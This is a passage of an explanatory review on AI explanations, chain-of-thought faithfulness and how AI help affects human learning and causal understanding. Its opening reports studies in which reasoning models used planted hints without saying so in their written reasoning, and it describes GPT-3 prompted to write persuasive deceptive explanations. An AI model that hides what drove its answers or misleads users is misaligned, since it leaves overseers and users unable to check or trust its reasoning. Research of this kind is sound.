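Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can simply look inside a large model and see why it gave an answer. But researchers can plant a cause and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in April 2025 with two reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. Its researchers added hints about the answers to questions and, when a model used a hint, checked whether its written steps said so. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that the rates fell to 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts, and that the models also mentioned hints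 less often on harder questions.

Developers have long since replaced both models, but the problem also occurs in other models and without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also justified answers to ordinary questions without mentioning the systematic biases behind them. Reasoning models did this too, though less than others. Whether a model discloses a hint can also depend heavily on the kind of hint. In a test by Cornish and Rogers described in *Lie to Me* (2026), which used 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

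*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint the model used, and Sun cites work suggesting that the steps may just be incomplete because the model has limited room to write them. Either way, the omission makes errors harder to catch, because a reader who doesn't know that an answer came from a hint has no reason to check whether the hint was right.

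Researchers also don't agree on how to measure faithfulness. Sun trained models to do better on one measure and found that their scores on others didn't consistently improve. A developer could therefore report a high score on one measure without having made the explanations more faithful in general.

An omitted reason matters most to people who need to know why the system gave its answer, such as rejected loan applicants. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that tells a woman she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller amount. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Everything in the explanation is true, so she could check all of it without finding out that her sex affected the decision.

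Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a language model's account of its own answer never really explains how it reached that answer. When someone asks for an explanation, the model generates more text without access to the computation that produced the first reply. Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief containing invented cases. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had replied that the case was real.

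The argument is weaker for steps a model writes before it answers, because those steps can influence the answer. Researchers can test for this influence by cutting the steps short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changes. The studies reviewed in *Lie to Me* suggest that how faithful these steps are depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

Sarkar still thinks these texts can be useful for critical thinking. A chatbot could say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. The reader would test these arguments and wouldn't need to believe that they described the system. This seems a sensible way to read any chatbot's explanation, but it requires people to be good at testing arguments.

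### Persuasive arguments for false answers

Explanations often don't help people catch wrong answers, as Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found with 1,192 people in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. About half the feedback was deliberately wrong. The researchers produced it by having GPT-3, now a very old model, complete phrases such as "This is TRUE because..." for false statements. Some people saw these explanations, and others saw only the label "true" or "false".

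A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively, so most of the combined effect came from the label.

People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less when the verdict didn't follow from the explanation than when it did, but they found no significant difference for true headlines.

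The researchers had filtered GPT-3's output for quality, so the experiment is a better guide to deliberate deception than to a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. They also seem to have made a fact-checking error in the trivia part. In a sample item, they labelled "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the figures above, which are for the headlines.

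### When an explanation exposes a mistake

An explanation is most likely to expose a wrong answer when the mistake leaves a visible flaw in the explanation and finding that flaw takes less work than redoing the task. A proposed route that passes through a wall meets both conditions. A population figure that contradicts the claim it should support nearly meets them, although many people miss it. A coherent argument based on false facts has no visible flaw, so readers have to open outside evidence to catch the error.

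People can easily check an explanation and still miss a wrong answer if the explanation leaves out what the answer depends on. For example, a councillor could confirm in a minute that programme B placed a larger share of its participants than A, but not learn that more of B's participants had work experience.

People also need a reason to check. Paying them fifty cents a maze was enough to make a difference, but a clerk in a hurry may use a well-written explanation mainly as reassurance. An employer who wants the clerk to catch mistakes has to allow time for checking.

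An explanation doesn't have to be faithful if people can test the answer itself. A programmer can run a piece of code, and a student can work through a proof. A loan officer can't wait five years to see whether an applicant repays, so the officer has to judge the system's reasons for its prediction. That requires an explanation that reports those reasons accurately, which a chatbot's explanation may not do even if it is fluent.

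## What people can do alone after using AI answers

People need some skill of their own to catch a wrong answer or a bad argument for one. They get much of that skill from practice, which an AI system that supplies answers can take away. For example, a student who copies "1/2" from a chatbot as the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 doesn't practise finding a common denominator or noticing if the result looks too large. A student who works out the problem hands in the same answer, so the difference between them only shows when they have to work alone.

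The idea that people learn less when they are given answers predates chatbots. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) describes an experiment on navigation aids in which everyone could see their position on a map and some people also got arrows showing when to turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but the people without arrows learned more.

A beginner who gets ready answers from AI may learn less than they would have by practising alone, and a skilled person may get worse at something they could already do. Nearly all the experiments so far are about learning. A learner who falls behind others hasn't necessarily lost any skill, so these results may not apply to experienced doctors or clerks.

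### Learning about food from an AI's explanations

Gajos and Mamykina showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. People answered three different questions about each fact: one to measure what they already knew, one with some form of help, and one without help to measure what they had learned. The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. It was always right, but the researchers told people only that it was right most of the time.

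The three experiments differed in what the Meal Assistant showed and when. In Experiment 1, people saw a recommended meal and an explanation of why it was the right choice before choosing. In Experiment 2, they chose first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In Experiment 3, they saw only the explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and had to work out which meal it favoured.

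Each person also answered some questions without the AI. After some of these, they learned only whether they were right, and after others they also read the explanation.

Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 60% to 70% has gained 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 0.25. For people whose scores fell, the researchers divided the drop by the starting score instead.

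| What the AI showed | People | Learning with the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" only | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after people had chosen | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three formats helped people choose better while they had the AI's help. On the same scale, scores improved by 0.34 to 0.42 on questions with AI help, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 on questions without it. But people who got a recommendation learned no more than they did from hearing "right" or "wrong", even though the fact they needed was on the screen. People who got only the explanation learned about as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. A replication with 300 people had the same pattern of results.

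The explanation-only format required very little extra work. After reading that avocados are fatty, people only had to look for the avocado. Even this was enough for them to learn, which is encouraging for people who design such systems.

In Experiment 2, people had to think about the meals before they saw any advice, but they showed no measurable learning. This fits poorly with the view that people learn whenever they make an effort. They did learn when they answered alone and then got feedback with the same explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional advice, or that those given advice may have accepted or rejected the recommended meal without thinking about the reason. The screen design may also have contributed, since green arrows pointed to the recommended answer in the first two experiments and to the explanation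 in the third.

No single experiment compared the explanation-only format with a recommendation plus an explanation. The comparison is between Experiment 1, whose participants were mostly unpaid volunteers, and Experiment 3, whose participants were mostly paid workers. The type of participant probably isn't the reason for the result, since people in the replication still learned and all of them were volunteers. But most people spent only a few minutes on the experiments, which tested memory for simple facts straight away. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking learned more from the explanation-only format than people who didn't (0.39 against 0.26).

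### A plain chatbot and a hint-giving tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea in school. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths with one of three kinds of support. One group had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only their textbook and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

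During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group in relative terms, so a student who would otherwise have got 60 marks would get about 50. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

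These results fit the idea that answers replace practice. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students often just asked the chatbot for the answer. But PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes students copying mistakes made by GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4, now an old model. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a later simulation of the experiment, points out that GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, had the correct solutions in its instructions. The two chatbots therefore differed in accuracy as well as in whether they held back the answer. Some of the 17% gap may have come from students learning wrong methods, and a newer model that gets school maths right would cause less of that harm.

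Students who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice grades but then did no better on the exam than students who had worked from a textbook. The tutor's hints did avoid most of the harm, and the result is usually described as a success for hints. But a teacher who saw only the practice grades would have expected a large gain on the exam.

Hints have had better results elsewhere. In *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, randomly chosen students used the Khan Academy exercise site with an AI tutor set to coach rather than give answers. Their maths achievement rose by a small amount, about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The students got the exercises and the tutor together, so the gain may not have come from the tutor.

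### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues measured whether people keep trying, which exam grades don't show. In three experiments with 1,222 people in total, one group worked through practice problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and a control group worked without it. Liu and colleagues then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Pay didn't depend on the answers, so people could skip any problem without losing money.

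| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, control | Skipped after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in Experiment 1 is unreliable. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, the experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. If all the excluded people had scored zero on the test, the gap would have vanished, with both full groups averaging about 55%.

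Liu and colleagues fixed this in Experiment 2. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based on their scores. This removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case the sudden change on the screen put people off. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, it was 7 points. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

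Experiment 3 used passages and questions like those on the SAT, an American college admission test. People answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three alone. The gaps were larger again: 13 points for correct answers and 7 for skips. However, this was the smallest experiment, and it screened people with only one question. The researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because that is too little time to read the texts.

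Skipped problems count as unsolved, so some of the drop in accuracy reflects reduced persistence. In each experiment, the extra skipping could account for at most about half of the gap in solved problems, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people gave up. After watching an assistant finish tasks in seconds, people may find their own pace painfully slow. And if they never struggle through a problem, they don't find out that they could have solved it. The experiments didn't test either reason, and annoyance at losing the assistant could also explain why people gave up. The control group in Experiment 2 lost only a panel of examples they had already seen, while the AI group lost something that could do the whole job for them.

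### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In Experiment 2, people who asked for answers did worse afterwards than people who asked for hints, as would be expected if copying causes the harm.

| How people said they used the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
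| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

However, participants chose for themselves whether to ask for answers, and those who did may have differed from those who asked for hints. All the groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was only three easy problems, which can't show much about how hard someone will work on a difficult one. People who ignored the assistant practised without AI, just like the control group, yet scored 12 points higher. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Similar differences could explain some of the low scores among people who asked for answers.

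Studies of other tasks find similar patterns and have the same weakness. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster. Access to AI was assigned at random, so the lower average is good evidence that having AI lowered scores. Screen recordings showed that people who handed the work to the assistant learned less than people who engaged with it, but the engineers chose how to use it, so this difference may partly reflect who made each choice.

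Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, recorded what people typed to a GPT-5.5 assistant while they played the end of a game of Othello. Players who often asked for the best move did better in that game but worse in two later games played without help. Players who often explained their own thinking did better in the later games. A few simple measures of their earlier skill didn't account for this, but a general habit of paying attention to the board might.

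Two experiments come closer to randomizing the behaviour itself. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes one, a 12-week chess course with over 200 students. Every student got AI tips at moments the system chose, and a randomly selected group also had a button to ask for help at any time. Students with the button improved by 30%, and students without it by 64%. The button group asked for help about five times per game in the first week and eleven times by the last, which left them less practice within each game. They also played 24% fewer training games.

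Asking for help reduced learning when the positions were difficult but within a student's reach, because those were the positions where a student working alone would have had the most to gain. Help with trivial positions, or with positions far beyond the student's level, made little difference. So an answer seems to reduce learning only when it replaces work the learner would have learned from.

In the other experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some people got feedback meant to make them reflect on how they were working. They asked the assistant for fewer complete solutions and then did better on a test without AI. This is better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own habits, although the feedback may also have helped in other ways. Access to the assistant alone made no significant difference to unaided scores.

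### AI help that did not lower later scores

Several other studies also found no average loss. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 132 people who solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from a list of clues. They worked alone for at least 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional AI help, and then alone again. The help was always correct. A "high-information" assistant revealed the positions of three objects, and a "low-information" one revealed the position of one.

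People with the high-information assistant did better while they had it, and afterwards they did about as well as the group without AI. The low-information group did somewhat worse afterwards, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

"High-information" here means that the assistant gave away more of the answer, without explaining anything. On average, this group didn't suffer most, although it should have under the simplest version of the practice argument. But people could ask for help only once per puzzle, lost a fifth of a point for asking if they then solved it, and had to place the other three objects themselves. Even the weaker half of the group asked for help on only 37% of puzzles. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate loss.

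The average combines opposite results for stronger and weaker solvers. Wu and colleagues scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute. In the final stage, people who had started in the stronger half scored 5.19 after high-information help and 4.82 without AI. People who had started in the weaker half scored 2.63 after the help and 3.36 without AI. The weaker solvers asked for help sooner and more often than the stronger ones, and were more likely to believe that they had found a strategy.

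Li and colleagues' Othello players did no worse for having had an assistant, either. In the later games, they finished with an average of a quarter of a disc more, on a 64-disc board, than a group of 100 people who had never had AI help. They were also more confident that they had done well. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proofs in which students with earlier access to AI got better homework scores than the others but did not differ significantly from them on an exam taken without AI.

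Two experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students who had used AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But the students had again chosen how to use it, so this difference may reflect who they were rather than how they used the AI.

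*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised writing with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised without it, but improved more on a writing test the next day. This result challenges the view that people learn in proportion to how hard they work.

These results may differ from those of the maths experiments because a well-written paragraph displays the skill that the writer is trying to learn, so someone can pick up a good deal by reading it, while the number "1/2" doesn't show how to subtract fractions. If this is right, answers without reasons should do the most harm in tasks where the result doesn't show the method, such as arithmetic, credit scoring or medical diagnosis. None of these experiments tested that directly. The next section examines whether understanding of causes suffers in particular.

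### Study time since ChatGPT

In most of these experiments, researchers decided who could use AI and when, and many of the experiments lasted an hour or less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects in ordinary study, using 3.2 million records of students working on ALEKS, an online maths platform, from 2015 to 2025. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they had to solve by moving points and lines on the screen. Anything that affected all maths students equally should have changed the results for both types of problem.

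After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, students began to spend less time on word problems relative to graph problems. By 2025 the fall had reached 26.9% among college students, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In a separate set of college placement tests, students also got faster at word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised. If they had become quicker at maths, they would have been faster in both settings. The researchers never observed anyone using AI, but these results are strong evidence that many students did.

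The evidence that students learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of getting a word problem right, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% (95% interval 2% to 44%). If 70% of students used to get a question right, a fall of 25% in the odds would lower that to about 64%.

In unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%. This rise and the fall under supervision could have separate causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain both. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher on word problems whatever has happened to their skills, so the rise is weak evidence about why supervised scores fell. A decline in reading ability, for example, could also have lowered supervised scores on word problems. The study times and test scores also came from different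 groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly.

### Short-term effects and lasting loss

A person who does badly five minutes after losing an assistant may be tired, irritated or still adjusting to working without it, and may be fine the next morning. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

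*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, people judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct verdict, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points.

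Accuracy on the new items, straight after people used the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may ultimately degrade people's ability to detect misinformation. But accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. It fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that people had learned nothing from the chatbot and had mostly recovered from whatever lowered their accuracy at the end of each session, which may just have been fatigue. The study also had no group without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused even the 15.3-point fall.

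The MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* adds that people judged better on their own when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, and worse when it had immediately given them the answer. But good judgement may have led to the guiding questions, because the chatbot received each person's first verdict and adapted its reply. The strongest link in the paper is between guiding questions and how well people judged items before discussing them with the chatbot.

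A few studies tested people after a longer delay. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarizes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Together with the chess course, this is the best evidence that the harm to learning can last. But this evidence concerns people who never fully learned something, and they could presumably learn it later with practice.

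There is much less evidence that people lose skills they already had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study, run at several medical centres, of colonoscopies, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced an AI system that helps to spot them, and in 22.4% afterwards. If the doctors' skills did decline, this harmed patients, because a missed adenoma stays in place.

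But nobody assigned the AI at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. The same paper cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which people did better with AI and no worse after losing it. To settle the question, a hospital would have to randomly choose which experienced doctors get the AI, take it away, and test the doctors immediately and again after they had time to get back into practice.

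## What people understand about causes

Test scores are a poor measure of whether people understand causes. A doctor can get better or worse at spotting adenomas without learning anything about why they grow, and a student can subtract fractions correctly by following a rule they don't understand. Very few experiments have tested how well people understand causes after using AI.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes a standard psychological test of causal learning, the contingency judgment task. People read 20 to 100 short records, each about a patient who did or didn't take a pill and did or didn't recover. They then rate the pill's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Suppose 30 of 40 patients recovered with the pill, and 15 of 20 recovered without it. The recovery rate is 75% either way, so the records are no evidence that the pill works. Someone who notices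 only the 30 recoveries after taking the pill will rate it much too highly.

To test an answer-only system, researchers could have some people practise this task with an AI that shows only whether each pill works, then ask everyone to judge a new pill without help. Very few experiments like this exist, if any.

### Mistaking predictors for causes

Tešić and Hahn (2022) came closer than most to a direct test in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They asked 93 people to advise a friend on how to raise his salary. Participants considered nine factors, including having an advanced degree, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse.

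A comparison group heard nothing about AI. A prediction group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group learned the same and also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. All participants rated how strongly they associated each factor with a higher salary and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more.

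The explanation group recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups, but didn't consider them better predictors than the prediction group did. In Pearl's terms, the explanations changed people's beliefs about intervention without changing their beliefs about association. The stronger recommendations were a mistake, because the explanations described only what would change the system's prediction. A penthouse is a sign of a high salary, but renting one won't get Tom a raise. The effect was small, and it wasn't significant for an advanced degree or the choice of sector, which people already considered good ways to earn more.

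A counterfactual explanation is less misleading when the system makes the decision itself. If a bank's system would have approved a loan had the applicant's income been higher, then income affected the decision. Tom's employer, however, doesn't use the prediction to set his salary.

Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people, some of whom read a note warning that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors might not cause higher salaries. Among people who saw explanations, the note reduced recommendations to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. But it seems to have reduced them for almost every factor, so it may have made people more doubtful in general without helping them tell causes from effects.

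People who got only the prediction were less inclined to recommend office plants and penthouses than people who also got an accurate explanation of it. These results don't fit the simple view that a lack of explanation makes people reason worse about causes.

Chatbots could give such warnings themselves, but they may not when people most need them. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), researchers showed four language models the same statistical relationship and asked for either academic scrutiny or practical recommendations. The models expressed less caution about causes when asked for practical recommendations. A follow-up prompt asking them to correct themselves restored some of that caution, but users who haven't noticed the problem are unlikely to send one.

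### Learning how a system decides

Explaining a system's answers should at least help people understand the system. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested this with two fictional apps, one that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving and one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle.

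Participants saw 16 of an app's decisions, each with an explanation. Some got causal explanations, for example that Elliot was under the alcohol limit because he drank on a full stomach. Others got counterfactual explanations, for example that he would have been over the limit if his stomach had been empty. Participants then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. So people's opinion of an explanation is a poor measure of what they learn from it.

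In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Counterfactual explanations led to slightly more accurate decisions overall, but they helped more only when the right answer was "under the limit" or "safe". Causal explanations helped more when it was "over the limit" or "unsafe". Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations work best when they mention the bad outcome.

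Two more experiments reversed all the apps' decisions and explanations, so that the alcohol app was always wrong. People found its explanations unhelpful, and their predictions matched its decisions only 42% of the time. They seem to have relied on what they already knew about alcohol. Predictions for the reversed chemical app matched its decisions 52% of the time.

Celar and Byrne conclude that people readily spot mistakes in familiar domains. But 16 explained decisions also seem to have taught people very little about how either app worked. Knowledge of alcohol could account for most of the 66% in the first experiment, since people did badly once the app contradicted that knowledge. They did little better than guessing with the chemical app, where they had no such knowledge. The cases were difficult because all were close to the limit. There was also no group without explanations, so the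 explanations may still have helped a little.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In one experiment, 16 Yale students rated their understanding of everyday devices, wrote a detailed explanation of how each one worked, and then rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Someone who feels sure they understand a zipper may discover, when they try to explain it, that they don't know what makes the teeth lock.

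The illusion of explanatory depth is stronger for causal systems than for facts, procedures or stories, according to a summary in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021). People who can name the parts of a machine tend to assume they know how the parts work together, and they seldom have to give a full explanation that would prove them wrong.

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI's predictions produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a prediction of whether the borrower would default. Shading showed how much each detail about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The shading was based on Shapley values, which divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the details:

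predicted risk = average risk + the contributions of all the details

In an invented example, the average risk is 30%, one borrower's bad credit record adds 20 points, and their university degree takes off 5, which gives 45%. These adjustments apply only to that borrower, although they look like a general rule about credit records and degrees. A bad credit record might add 8 points for someone else, because its effect can depend on the borrower's other details.

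Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people under supervision and then with 107 online. Both groups felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested them. This shows they had been overconfident about how the AI worked, but the study didn't measure whether they understood why borrowers default.

Chatbots can also make people overestimate how well they can explain things. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Some first got explanations from a version of ChatGPT, which made them overestimate more. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, notes that searching the internet for explanations also increases this overestimation, measured as the gap between how well people expect to explain something and how they later rate the explanation they gave.

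The chatbot in that study gave explanations, so the result may not apply to answer-only systems. A student given only the answer "1/2" has less reason to think they understand the method than one given a clear page of steps, and might even notice more easily that they don't.

Asking people to explain something themselves seems to reduce the illusion of understanding. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) found that after people explained in detail how a political policy would work, they felt they understood it less and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for their preferences did not have these effects.

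The result about understanding has held up better than the result about moderation. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated two of the experiments in three studies with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their views became no more moderate. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another failed replication by Walker and colleagues in 2023. A council that asks its members to explain how a recommended programme would get people into work might learn how little they know, but it shouldn't expect them to change their votes.

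### When causal information leads to worse decisions

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, found that whether people decide better after being told the causes of a problem depends on the decision. In four online experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions about everyday problems, such as how a new student could avoid gaining weight. Some also saw a diagram or a short text showing what causes what. The researchers created this material themselves, in the style of diagrams that machine-learning software can produce from data.

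The table shows how often people chose the answer that the researchers considered correct.

| Question | People | No causal information | With causal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | 1,146 | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Managing diabetes, people without it | 559 | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 23 | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Reducing risk in retirement savings | 575 | 70.3% | 58.0% |

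A diagram helped people without diabetes answer a question about diabetes, but it made answers to a question about weight worse. Both results recurred in a new sample. The diagram also lowered the share of people who were very confident about the weight question from 83% to 70%. Among people without diabetes, it raised the share who were very confident about the diabetes question from 42% to 69%.

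Zheng and colleagues suggest that people struggle to combine new causal information with beliefs they already hold. Nearly everyone has ideas about weight, but people without diabetes have few about managing the disease. People also answered about 80% of questions correctly when given causal information about imaginary robots and factory switches, about which they had no earlier beliefs.

The evidence for this account is mixed. Only 23 people in the diabetes experiment had type 2 diabetes, so their lower score with the diagram could easily be due to chance. Causal information lowered scores on the savings question whether or not people had experience of retirement plans or thought they knew a lot about finance. The questions also differed in many ways, so some diagrams may have pointed more clearly to the right answer.

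In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to describe how they reached their answers to four such questions. Accuracy was 61.6% without causal information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. Among people who saw a diagram, those who said they relied entirely on it did best. Among people who read a text, those who found it partly matched their beliefs did worse. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people have trouble reconciling two sources of information.

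Some of the "mistakes" in these studies were reasonable, however. One participant preferred exercise to a healthy diet because a diet takes effort every day. That is worth considering when advising a busy student, since a diet she gives up won't work. The researchers' diagrams showed what affects weight, but not what she would keep doing.

### Intellectual debt

An individual can often manage without understanding something if someone else understands it. Zittrain's idea of intellectual debt concerns answers that work although nobody knows why. His main example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897. He dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, but the pharmacologist John Vane found the main mechanism in 1971. Even so, people benefited from the drug for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. The explanation then helped researchers look for better painkillers.

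Zittrain calls relying on unexplained answers a debt because people benefit at once and put off explaining why the answers work, sometimes forever. Drug companies have long tested substances by trial and error and sold the ones that worked. Machine learning extends this approach to many other fields because it finds patterns that predict well without providing a theory of why they hold. Without a theory, it is hard to predict when an answer will stop working.

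Combining unexplained answers also multiplies the gaps in our understanding. Ten drugs form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If nobody knows how the drugs work, doctors can find harmful combinations only by testing them or by seeing patients fall ill. AI systems interact in a similar way when one system's output becomes another's data. A mistake by the first system may then look like a fact to anyone who checks only the second.

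Zittrain also describes two online booksellers who each priced a used biology book according to the other's price. One charged 99.83% of its rival's price, and the rival charged 127.059% of the first seller's, so each round of updates multiplied the prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $50 book would cost more than $1 million after 42 rounds. The actual book reached $1.7 million. Anyone who saw both rules could have predicted this, so it is an example of systems interacting badly rather than of intellectual debt. But such a problem would be harder to foresee if nobody could explain how either seller's system set its prices.

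Zittrain thinks people can accept answers they can't explain. They can use an AI's pizza recipe, for example, without knowing why it tastes good. For more serious uses, he wants society to record where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which to investigate first.

### Using what nobody understands

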